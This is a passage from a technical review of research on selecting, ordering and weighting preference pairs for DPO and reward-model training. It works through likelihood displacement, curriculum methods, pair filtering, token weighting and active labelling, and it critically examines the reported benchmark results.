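Results on RewardBench give some support to this idea. On its hard chat pairs, the reward models that Qi and colleagues trained on the hardest tenth beat those trained on a random tenth by 1.6 to 13.6 points, while the advantage for their language models was about 1 point in win rate. But "SDPO" also beat random selection on the hard chat pairs, by 1.5 to 5.1 points, so a model may improve on hard test pairs without needing hard training pairs.

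Earlier work on question answering had suggested the same thing. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024) summarises experiments at the research institute Ai2 on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained models on questions at one level of difficulty and tested them at another. On college-level science questions, models trained on third-grade questions did almost as well as models trained on college questions, and models trained on high-school questions did just as well. The results held whether the researchers showed the model examples in its prompt, fitted a simple classifier on top of it, or fine-tuned a small number of added parameters.

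Hard questions also tend to cost more to label, and even experts get them wrong. Hase says that some hard data can cost twice as much as easy data from the same field and contain twice as much noise. Under those conditions, training on easy data could give better results on the hard test than training on hard data did.

A likely reason is that the models had already seen most of the science in their original training, and the examples mainly showed them what kind of answer to give. Preference training often has to teach more than that, so later results with preference pairs are mixed. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs gave better results across three training methods, but Selective DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on school mathematics.

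Easy-to-hard generalisation also relies on easy and hard questions both having correct answers. A model that has learned to answer third-grade questions correctly can apply this to college questions. Pair D, on whether to repay the debt or invest, has no correct answer. Easy pairs can teach a model that debts grow and that arithmetic errors make a response worse, but they carry little information about how people weigh safety against profit. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and RewardBench can't show whether a model has learned this, since each requires one response to count as better.

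## Can hard pairs be made useful by changing their order or the training loss?

Changing the training order or loss can probably make some hard pairs useful, but few experiments include the control run that would show why a method worked. Most studies that found hard pairs harmful used ordinary DPO, so the harm could come partly from DPO.

### How DPO can make both responses less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the implicit reward gap, which measures how much training has raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The gap grows when the chosen response becomes more likely. It also grows when both responses become less likely but the rejected one falls further, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

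Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 20% and the rejected one 18%. (Real responses have tiny probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) The table shows two ways training could change these probabilities, with $\beta = 1$.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Any other response | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 18% | 62% | 0 | 0.69 |
| What developers want | 30% | 9% | 61% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
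| Likelihood displacement | 10% | 3% | 87% | 1.10 | 0.29 |

The last two rows have the same gap and the same loss, so DPO does not favor either. With displacement, however, training has moved 25 percentage points of probability to responses that no rater compared. Those responses might be better than the chosen one or much worse.

Similar responses invite displacement because the model computes both with the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which to change the parameters to make each response more likely. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

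$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step never shrinks the gap. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. If the two gradients are at right angles, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 0 and the chosen response always becomes more likely. If they overlap, it can become less likely. For example, with $g_w = (1,1)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, the chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −2. Overlap doesn't always make the chosen response less likely, since two identical responses would have identical gradients and neither would change.

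Pang and colleagues suspect that displacement is why small-margin pairs harm DPO, but their evidence is indirect. They track loss, accuracy and reward margin during training, none of which measures whether the chosen response itself became less likely.

They also tried known remedies for displacement on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but none beat plain DPO, which reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Using a score called CHES to filter out the pairs most prone to displacement gave 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when they kept half. Three changes to the loss gave 4.3% to 4.6%. One of them, DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. If displacement were the main problem, at least one of these remedies should have helped. Perhaps they needed different training settings,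 or perhaps hard pairs hurt performance mainly in some other way.

### Imitating hard pairs instead of comparing them

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which keeps the hard pairs but stops comparing their responses. To check that these pairs were harmful under DPO, they first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by explicit margin, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama 3 8B on each set. Models trained on pairs with wider margins had higher win rates.

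MixDPO then trains the model in two stages. It first runs DPO on the pairs with a margin of at least 0.5, from the widest margin to the narrowest. Next it runs SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the collection. SFT only raises the probability of the chosen response, so it can't cause displacement on those pairs.

The table gives win rates as percentages, judged by GPT-4.1, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers a language model grades.

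| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

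MixDPO has the best length-controlled win rate for both models, but on Arena-Hard, Llama scored 3.8 points lower with it than with plain DPO. Pang and colleagues nevertheless write that MixDPO consistently beats the alternatives on all three benchmarks. They also credit the SFT stage with curbing long answers. The Llama results show little sign of this, since the raw win rate is 22 points above the length-controlled one, about the same difference as for Selective DPO.

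The comparison with Selective DPO may not be fair either. On the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, the reported length-controlled win rate is 3.3% for Selective DPO, 19.5% for plain DPO and 29.5% for MixDPO. Filtering out the wrong pairs would be unlikely to lower the win rate that much on its own, so something probably went wrong in the Selective DPO run.

MixDPO seems to avoid one drawback of removing hard pairs. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Mistral 7B scored 38.5% after SFT, 30.5% after DPO, 28.5% after Selective DPO and 38.5% after MixDPO. For Llama, the scores of the three preference methods were within 1.5 points of one another.

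Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest margin in the ratings, which would mean that the hard pairs in this method, those below 0.5, are exact ties. The label on a tie is arbitrary, so SFT on the "chosen" response gives the model more text to imitate but no information about preferences. The experiment can therefore show only that the responses in close comparisons may be worth copying, not that the comparisons contain a useful preference signal.

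Even that isn't certain, because the benefit could come from ending with a little SFT on any decent responses. The ablation compares three runs that share the DPO stage on easier pairs. One then stops, one continues with DPO on the hard pairs, and one continues with SFT. The SFT run had a notably higher length-controlled win rate than the run that stopped, and its raw win rate wasn't much lower. So the SFT stage had some benefit, but the ablation doesn't test SFT on an equal number of chosen responses from easy pairs, which is needed to tell whether the benefit depends on using hard pairs.

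In another experiment, they simulated errors in the ratings by swapping the hardest 10% of pairs with the next-hardest 10%, so that the hardest went through DPO and the next-hardest through SFT. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, below plain DPO. The amount of SFT was the same, so extra SFT doesn't guarantee a gain. But the swap changed both the SFT data and the DPO data, so the drop could mean that hard pairs are better for SFT, or just that DPO on near-ties does harm. Dropping the hardest pairs altogether and using the next-hardest for SFT would distinguish these explanations.

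Moving more pairs to SFT made the results worse. Raising the threshold to 1 moved 18,653 pairs and lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate to 6.5%. A threshold of 1.5 moved 30,653 pairs and lowered it to 3.8%, almost exactly where the model had started. (The first count implies that about 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs have a margin below 1, but Pang and colleagues say elsewhere that half do.) SFT comes after DPO, so a long SFT stage may undo what the model learned from DPO. Pang and colleagues tested no threshold below 0.5, and there may be no lower one to test.

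The choice of difficulty measure also affected the result. Llama scored 7.1% with pairs sorted by a reward model's margin and 8.8% with pairs sorted by the distance between the responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning). Both scores are below plain DPO's, but these runs used a tenth of the main run's learning rate, which might explain the difference. On the instruct model, sorting by reward margin worked almost as well as sorting by ratings.

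### Building a curriculum from easy to hard

A developer who generates the responses can control how hard the pairs are instead of measuring difficulty afterwards. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models trained on another language model's judgments.

They prompt a model in three ways: normally, with instructions to give a good answer, and with instructions to give a bad one. When a user complains about a neighbour's loud music, the good answer might sympathise about the lost sleep, while the bad one might swear. Two answers to the normal prompt might both offer sympathy and suggest talking to the neighbour, which makes it much harder to tell which is better.

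The reward model trains on four kinds of pairs in order, with a quarter of the prompts for each.

| Stage | Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberately good | Deliberately bad | Assumed |
| 2 | Ordinary | Deliberately bad | Assumed |
| 3 | Deliberately good | Ordinary | Assumed |
| 4 | Better of two ordinary answers | The other | Llama 3.3 70B |

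The method needs a judge to label only the last quarter of the pairs and uses assumed labels for the rest. The assumed labels are less reliable when a small model writes the responses. In the middle stages, GPT-4o disagreed with the assumed order for 11–15% of pairs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 4–9% from Llama 3 8B and 1–3% from Qwen 2.5 32B.

Lin, Li and colleagues then used each reward model for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over the harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation tasks.

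| Reward model's training data | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 83.0% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Good-against-bad pairs only | 82.3% | 84.7% | 89.3% |
| All four stages, easy to hard | 91.0% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| All four stages, in shuffled order | 84.0% | 86.0% | 89.7% |
| All four stages, hard to easy | 79.3% | 81.0% | 89.0% |

Training on only the easiest pairs worked slightly worse than training on ordinary pairs, in line with other evidence that the easiest material isn't enough. The full curriculum did best for every model and task. Its reward models also improved most on test pairs where human raters had been unsure of their choice.

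The effect of order looks large, since ordered stages beat shuffled stages by 6 to 7 points on average. But the shuffled version still shows the model each kind of pair in a separate block, whereas ordinary training would mix all four kinds in every batch. The result shows that a bad order of blocks does harm, but without a run on mixed batches, it doesn't show that a good order beats mixing the pairs.

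Runs that used ordinary pairs throughout, sorted from largest to smallest reward difference, give a cleaner estimate of the effect of order. When the differences were computed with the reward model being trained, sorting raised the average win rate over ordinary training by 4.7 points for Gemma, 2.3 for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. When they were computed with a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model, the changes were +4.0, −0.7 and 0.0. Order seems to matter when it follows which pairs are currently easy for the model being trained, but less than the comparison with shuffled stages suggests. Individual results varied by 1 to 4 points across five runs, so the smaller gains could be noise.

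### Order, or less training on hard pairs?

For DPO, the evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes from training less on hard pairs. Gao and colleagues found that once they had removed the hard pairs, shuffling the easy ones made little difference. Pang and colleagues report that sorting pairs from easy to hard beat random order. That result seems to support a curriculum, but sorting can also have much the same effect as removing the hard pairs, because they come last and produce only small updates if the learning rate has fallen by then.

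The training runs use a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave towards zero. If one such schedule covers a run sorted from easy to hard, the last 12% of the pairs receive only about 0.3% of the total learning rate, and the last half receive about 18%. In a shuffled run, any group of pairs receives its proportional share on average. The hardest pairs therefore barely change the sorted model. Repeating the comparison with a constant learning rate would show whether the order itself helps.

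This can't be the full explanation, because the models that Gao and colleagues trained on sorted pairs got worse once they reached the difficult ones. The learning rate must still have been high enough at that point for those pairs to harm the models.

*Curriculum-RLAIF* provides better evidence that changing the order helps, but its "hard" pairs would count as normal in most studies, because each consists of two ordinary answers from the same model. Lin, Li and colleagues put artificially easy pairs before normal ones, whereas Gao and colleagues remove the hardest of the normal ones. Both changes could improve a model. *Curriculum-RLAIF* also trains reward models, which aren't subject to likelihood displacement because they give each text a score rather than a probability.

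The reversed curriculum may have failed for a reason unrelated to difficulty. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to judge answers that the language model writes without any special instructions. A reward model that finishes on ordinary pairs has just practised on such text, while one that finishes on deliberately bad answers has practised on text it will rarely meet. (Curricula for problems with checkable answers raise other questions, since the labels there aren't in doubt.)

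### Dropping suspect pairs during training

Filtering a collection in advance treats a pair as bad for the whole run. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, propose a method called RAPPO that decides afresh in every batch. It computes how likely the reference model is to write each response, and picks out the pairs for which

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \le \tau$$

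With $\tau = 1$, these are the pairs whose rejected response is at least as likely as the chosen one. RAPPO drops the $q$ of these pairs with the highest current loss and trains on the rest of the batch.

In one experiment, dropping one pair from each batch of 32 raised the average reward score from 1.55 with DPO to 1.66 and cut the rate of toxic output from 6.3% to 2.6%. Dropping four pairs gave 1.68 and 2.3%, but dropping eight lowered the reward to 1.64. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Zhu and colleagues report that helpfulness was 34.8% higher than with DPO and the harmlessness score 21% lower. They present both as gains, so a lower harmlessness score presumably means less harm.

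It is surprising that one pair in 32 could matter so much, because a pair's weight in the DPO gradient can't exceed 1. If the other 31 pairs each have a weight of 0.5, as they do at the start of training, the worst pair accounts for at most 6% of the total weight. Later, when the model has learned most pairs and their weights have fallen to 0.1, the worst pair could account for 24%. That fits the idea that a few mislabelled pairs come to dominate training, but instructive pairs that the model gets wrong would also dominate, and RAPPO would drop them too.

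The rule has two other weaknesses. Under DPO, every pair begins with the same loss, so the first rankings are arbitrary. Also, a longer text is normally less likely than a shorter one, so the ratio as Zhu and colleagues define it will often be small just because the chosen response is longer. Length plays no role in pair C from the savings example, where the responses differ only in two digits. The model would assign both responses nearly the same probability, and whether the rule treated the pair as suspect would depend on which digits happened to be more likely under the reference model.

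### Weighting words within a pair

When two responses differ in only a few words, those words may be the only part the model should learn from. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the weight of individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. In this paper, "ambiguous" refers to tokens with the same or a similar meaning in both responses, not to disagreement between people about which response is better.

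Li and colleagues' argument concerns a token that appears in both responses. DPO trains the model to make it more likely in the chosen response and less likely in the rejected one. If the text before the token is nearly the same in both, the two gradients nearly cancel and the model learns little from the token, which is harmless by itself. Any harm would have to come from shared tokens in different contexts, where the gradients conflict without cancelling, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced these gradients during training.

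The method, AAO, compares every token's embedding with those in the other response and gives the token a similarity score $S$ between 0 and 1. The score determines its weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} (1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > a \\ 1 & \text{if } b \le S \le a \\ 1+S & \text{if } S < b \end{cases}$$

A small added network sets the thresholds $a$ and $b$ during training. A token with a similarity of 0.9 would typically get a weight of 0.01, so it would contribute almost nothing to the loss, while one with a similarity of 0.3 might get 1.3. (The printed formula for $S$ would give every token a score of 1, so the scores are presumably rescaled across all tokens, as the paper's text suggests.) Oddly, below $b$, the weight falls as a token becomes more distinctive, down to 1 for a token unlike anything in the other response.

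Li and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | AAO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 22.5 | 27.5 | 28.4 | 26.0 | 30.6 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.9 | 47.5 | 48.1 | 29.6 | 33.5 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B base | 20.5 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
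| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 35.9 | 36.7 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 24.2 |

AAO beat DPO in every comparison and added almost no training time. Its lead over SimPO is below 1 point on AlpacaEval 2, which is too small to mean much, but reaches 10 points on Arena-Hard for Llama. Models trained with random token weights scored 2.5 to 9.5 points lower than plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so uneven weights alone don't explain the gain.

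To train the network that sets AAO's thresholds, Li and colleagues add two losses, one of which raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as the SFT loss does. If that loss also updates the language model, AAO combines token weighting with extra SFT, and its results are ambiguous in the same way as MixDPO's. Li and colleagues report that DPO lowered the probability of the model's most likely token and that AAO reduced this effect, but either the weighting or the extra SFT could explain the reduction. Their ablation found that both added losses contributed to the final scores.

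AAO could also fail on hard pairs where a few tokens matter most, such as pair C. The words that its two responses share should get a low weight, but embeddings of different numbers are often similar too. AAO might therefore also give a low weight to the digits, which are the only difference between the right answer and the wrong one.

### Weighting pairs by uncertainty

Weighting is a softer version of filtering because it keeps doubtful pairs in the training set but reduces their effect on the model. For example, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) weights each pair by the estimated probability that its label is correct.

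Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, instead ask how reliable the two answers are. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a set of plausible answers with a guarantee. It works in four steps:

- Give every answer a score for how unusual it is. If the model's probabilities are available, the score is the answer's negative log-probability. Otherwise it depends mainly on how often the model gives that answer when sampled repeatedly.
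- Compute the scores of known answers to a small set of calibration questions. Chen and colleagues use 100.
- Find the cut-off that would admit, say, 80% of those answers.
- For a new question, keep every answer whose score is below the cut-off. The resulting set contains a correct answer at least 80% of the time.

They build two sets, A and B, with coverage levels of 0.8 and 0.5. A pair gets the weight $q_a$ if both responses belong to A, $q_b$ if both belong to B, and the average of the two if they belong to different sets. The DPO loss for the pair becomes

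$$-u \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

where $u$ is the weight. The same weight can also multiply the loss of a reward model.

Chen and colleagues tested their weighting on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three datasets and both DPO and reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o grading the answers out of 100. Weighting raised the score in all 18 comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. These gains are small, but ordinary DPO added only 1.7 points to the SFT models on average, and weighting added another 1.0. Chen and colleagues describe their method as comparable to those that weight pairs by the uncertainty of the preference, so focusing on the answers doesn't seem to give it a clear advantage.

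The weights may not vary enough to do more. If $q_a$ and $q_b$ equal the coverage levels, the most trusted pair counts only 1.6 times as much as the least trusted. It also isn't clear that the weights vary in the right direction. Chen and colleagues treat membership in the higher-coverage set as a sign of reliability, but an 80% set has to be more permissive than a 50% set, so the answers that qualify only for the larger set are more unusual. The coverage guarantee also applies to the set as a whole, not to each answer in it.

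More importantly for ambiguous cases, confidence in each response doesn't show that people agree on which is better. A model could be confident in both responses in pair D, on whether to clear the debt or invest, and the pair would then get a high weight even though people disagree about it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, addresses this more directly by accounting for the reliability of the human feedback during training. However, measuring disagreement takes several labels per pair, so such a method could improve the model while using more labels.

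Lowering the weight of a disputed pair doesn't correct the reward gap that DPO trains toward. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the cautious advice in pair D. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right gap is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Given a single label for the cautious advice, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap, and a smaller weight only slows this down. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a loss that instead trains the implicit reward gap to match the difference between two explicit reward scores. With a target of 0.2, the model would be trained to score the responses as nearly equal, and continuing to lower either one's probability would not keep reducing the loss.

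This approach treats a close pair as evidence that the two responses are similarly good, which DPO can't do, but it needs scores whose differences reflect how much better one response is. For example, if a reward model scored the cautious advice 4 points higher, the model would learn to favour it 98% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) develops related losses that use ratings together with rankings, and reports that they outperform the earlier reward-matching loss.

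## Does labelling the pairs a model is unsure about save labels?

Labelling the pairs a model is unsure about can save labels, but only with some methods of choosing them. The savings are clearest for small reward models trained on a fixed pool of pairs. In the broadest test on language models, labelling random pairs usually worked better.

Qi and colleagues prune pairs that raters have already labelled, which saves no labels. Active selection starts from unlabelled pairs and uses the current model to choose which ones to send to raters.

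### One round of active selection

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used a typical version of the procedure. Their method, BAL-PM, trains a reward model on people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. It starts with 320 labelled pairs and a pool of about 92,000 unlabelled ones. A round then goes like this:

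1. Train an ensemble, a group of small reward models, on the pairs labelled so far. Each member is a small network on top of a 7-billion-parameter language model whose own parameters stay fixed.
2. Compute every member's prediction for every pair in the pool.
3. Score each pair by how much the members disagree and by how unusual its prompt is compared with those already labelled.
4. Pick 320 pairs with high scores and send them to raters.
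5. Add the new labels to the training set and start again with fresh members.

After 75 rounds, the training set holds about 24,000 labels. Raters had labelled the whole pool years earlier, and the experiment revealed each label only when the method picked that pair. Retraining after every label would give better-informed choices, but raters work in parallel and would spend most of their time waiting.

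### Why plain uncertainty is a poor guide

The simplest rule is to label the pairs for which the model's prediction is closest to 50%. More labels help if the prediction is near 50% because the model hasn't learned enough yet, but not if the model has learned that raters split evenly.

An ensemble can separate the two. Suppose that all ten members give the first response in one pair a 50% chance of winning. For another pair, five members say 95% and five say 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. The mutual information between the label and the model measures how much a label would reveal about which member is right:

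$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of member $k$, and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the part that would remain even if we knew which member to trust.

The first term is $H(0.5) = 1$ bit for both pairs. When every member predicts 50%, the second term is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. For the divided ensemble, the second term is $H(0.95) \approx 0.29$ bits, which leaves about 0.71. A single label on that pair shifts the odds between the two camps by 19 to 1. On the other pair, no label could favour one member over another, so only the divided pair is worth paying for. (Fisher information measures much the same thing for small changes around a single model's parameters.)

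Mutual information is high only when the disagreement is strong. If the two groups predicted 60% and 40%, it would be just 0.03 bits.

Mutual information also can't detect a weakness that all members share. In pair C from the savings example, only one response gets the sum right. If no member can work out compound interest, all of them may predict 50%, and the pair will then score 0 even though every competent rater would choose the same response.

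For ordinary preference data, though, the distinction matters a lot. Melo and colleagues put agreement between raters at 60–75% in such data, so more labels won't remove much of a reward model's uncertainty. Their method did much worse when they replaced mutual information with total uncertainty.

### Too many labels on the same prompt

Mutual information alone wasn't enough either. According to Melo and colleagues, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried it for reward models in 2022, using an ensemble of fully fine-tuned language models, and found it no better than random selection. Melo and colleagues got the same result on the Reddit data with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

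The proposed explanation is redundancy. The pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so most Reddit posts appear in several pairs. If the ensemble members disagree about one pair of summaries of a post, they will probably disagree about the others too. Labelling one pair might resolve most of that disagreement, but the scores aren't updated while the batch is being filled, so the rule selects all of them. It sometimes picked the same post more than ten times in one batch, and only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct.

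BAL-PM therefore adds a term for variety. With the settings that Melo and colleagues chose, it picks the pair with the highest value of

$$I(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\,\big[\log D(x) - \psi(n(x)+1)\big]$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from a prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ counts how many prompts within that neighbourhood already have labels, $\psi$ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to variety. The first labelled neighbour lowers the term in brackets by 1, the second by a half and the third by a third. Updating these counts after each pick takes little compute because it requires no retraining.

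With this rule, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to predict raters' choices equally well on Reddit test pairs. On comparisons of news summaries, which it hadn't trained on, it needed 68% fewer. With the larger base models, the saving on Reddit was 31–33%. BAL-PM also beat three methods that avoid duplicates by adding randomness to the selection, and removing either of its two terms made it worse.

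Melo and colleagues also report that 24,000 labels chosen by BAL-PM matched the full collection of 92,858. Most of this 74% cut probably reflects redundancy in the collection. If the 33% saving over random selection holds at that point, about 36,000 randomly chosen pairs would also have matched the full collection.

The figures don't count the validation set of 33,083 labelled pairs that the researchers used to decide when to stop training and to tune the settings. That is more pairs than BAL-PM selected in the whole experiment. Random selection used the same validation set, so the comparison is fair, and a smaller set might have been enough. But a developer who starts without labels would have to pay for some to use for validation.

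The savings also apply only to the reward model, which Melo and colleagues didn't use to train a language model. Their evidence that better predictions lead to better responses comes from earlier work and from a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1.

### Uncertainty that doesn't need reducing

A model can be quite sure that one response is better than another but unsure how much better it is. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that further labels on such a pair are wasted if the goal is to order every pair correctly.

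Many active methods borrow their criteria from the statistics of experimental design. Shen and colleagues use D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the total Fisher information. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair. Both criteria depend on the width of the confidence interval around a pair's reward difference, but not on where the interval lies. Zhao and Jun instead score a pair by its remaining uncertainty, which is the half-width of the interval minus the absolute value of the estimated difference. If the score is negative, the interval excludes zero and the order of the two responses is settled.

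Here are three pairs with invented numbers:

| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Confidence interval | Width | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, size of lead unknown | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Known near-tie | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Winner unknown | 1.0 | −0.8 to 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Zhao and Jun's rule picks the pair whose winner is still unknown. Choosing the widest interval would instead select the pair with a clear winner, whose order is already known, and choosing the smallest estimated difference would select the near-tie, where even many labels would change little.

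In one example of the possible saving, labels on any one of $d$ pairs reveal nothing about the others. Every pair has a reward difference of 1 except for one close pair with a difference of $\epsilon$. Always labelling the pair with the widest confidence interval means cycling through all $d$ pairs until the close one is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. A rule that drops each pair once its order is clear needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

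For the general case, they prove a guarantee for a second, more elaborate method. With a probability the developer chooses, it orders every pair correctly, and the number of labels it needs depends mainly on

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda} \max_{z} \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(v \cdot z)^2}$$

As before, $z$ is the feature difference between two responses and $v$ is the vector of true weights. $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives, and $H(\lambda)$ is the resulting Fisher information per label. The numerator measures how imprecise the estimate of a pair's reward difference is, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. The pairs whose rewards are close and whose difference is hard to estimate therefore determine how many labels are needed. Zhao and Jun also show that no method with the same guarantee can improve much on this term, as long as the reward differences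 aren't too large.

The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that there are no exact ties. Near-ties take many labels to settle. If labels on the pair itself are the only evidence, establishing the order with 95% confidence takes roughly 20 labels when the true reward difference is 1, and about 1,500 when it is 0.1. Getting the order wrong in the second case would do little harm, because the two responses are almost equally good. For technical reasons, the method with the guarantee also labels all the pairs it selected a second time at the end.

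Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on real data, the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs of HH-RLHF. They trained a linear reward model on the fixed features of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using the pairs in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was consistently higher with this rule than with random selection or four other methods. D-optimal design started well and then stalled, while picking the smallest estimated differences started slowly and caught up.

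Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models judged the choices and favoured the new rule over all five alternatives, although some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun compare methods at equal numbers of labels and don't say how many labels their rule saves.

### Choosing pairs while a language model trains

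DPO has no separate reward model whose uncertainty could guide the choice of pairs, and the pool changes as the language model learns to write different responses. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects pairs using the language model's own gradients. In each round, the model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 possible pairs. The method selects 50 of them, obtains labels and trains the model with DPO before the next round.

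It picks the pairs with the highest value of

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta r(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_2)$$

where $r$ is the implicit reward and $V$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the pairs already selected. A pair scores high if training on it would change the model in a direction that earlier pairs haven't covered. The method updates $V$ after every pick, which also discourages duplicates within a batch. To keep the calculation manageable, Lin, Verma and colleagues compute gradients for a small set of added parameters and compress them to 8,192 numbers.

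This score measures novelty, despite the name "uncertainty". It doesn't include the model's prediction, so a pair on which the model is 98% sure can score as high as one at 50%. It also doesn't measure whether raters would agree. It should give low scores to pairs of near-identical responses, such as pair A, because their gradients almost cancel. But it should also give pair C a low score for the same reason, even though two swapped digits there decide which answer is right.

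Lin, Verma and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Gemma 2B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 2 7B on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. With equal numbers of labels, models trained on the pairs it selected generally earned higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier active methods. In one setting, all the methods earned about the same average reward by the last round. The researchers say the choice of method tends to matter less for larger models. They do not report how many labels ActiveDPO saves.

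A reward model trained on human preferences, rather than people, labelled the pairs in these experiments. It also scored the results, so the tests measure how quickly a language model learns to produce responses that this reward model scores highly. The comparison with one of the active methods, APO, is also uneven, because APO kept using old responses while ActiveDPO generated new ones each round.

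### A wider test against random selection

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran a similar kind of training with a different selection rule, which they call active preference learning (APL). It has two stages:

- Choose the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over several sampled responses. These are prompts to which the model might respond in many ways.
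- Among the pairs of responses to those prompts, choose the ones with the largest absolute implicit reward gap.

The second stage chooses pairs the model is confident about. Labelling these pairs can reveal confident mistakes, which DPO then corrects with large updates. But if the model is usually right when it is confident, such mistakes are rare, and most of the labels will barely change the model.

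The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with 10,000 examples for each. The models were Gemma 2B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, all after SFT. Each run had 625 training steps with 64 pairs per step, and both selection methods had the same labelling budget. The labels came from one of three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork or the safety-specific Beaver) or from a version of GPT-5. The same model that labelled the pairs also compared the trained model's responses with those of the SFT model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

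The table gives the results with GPT-5 judges, the strongest in the study. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, across seven benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense.

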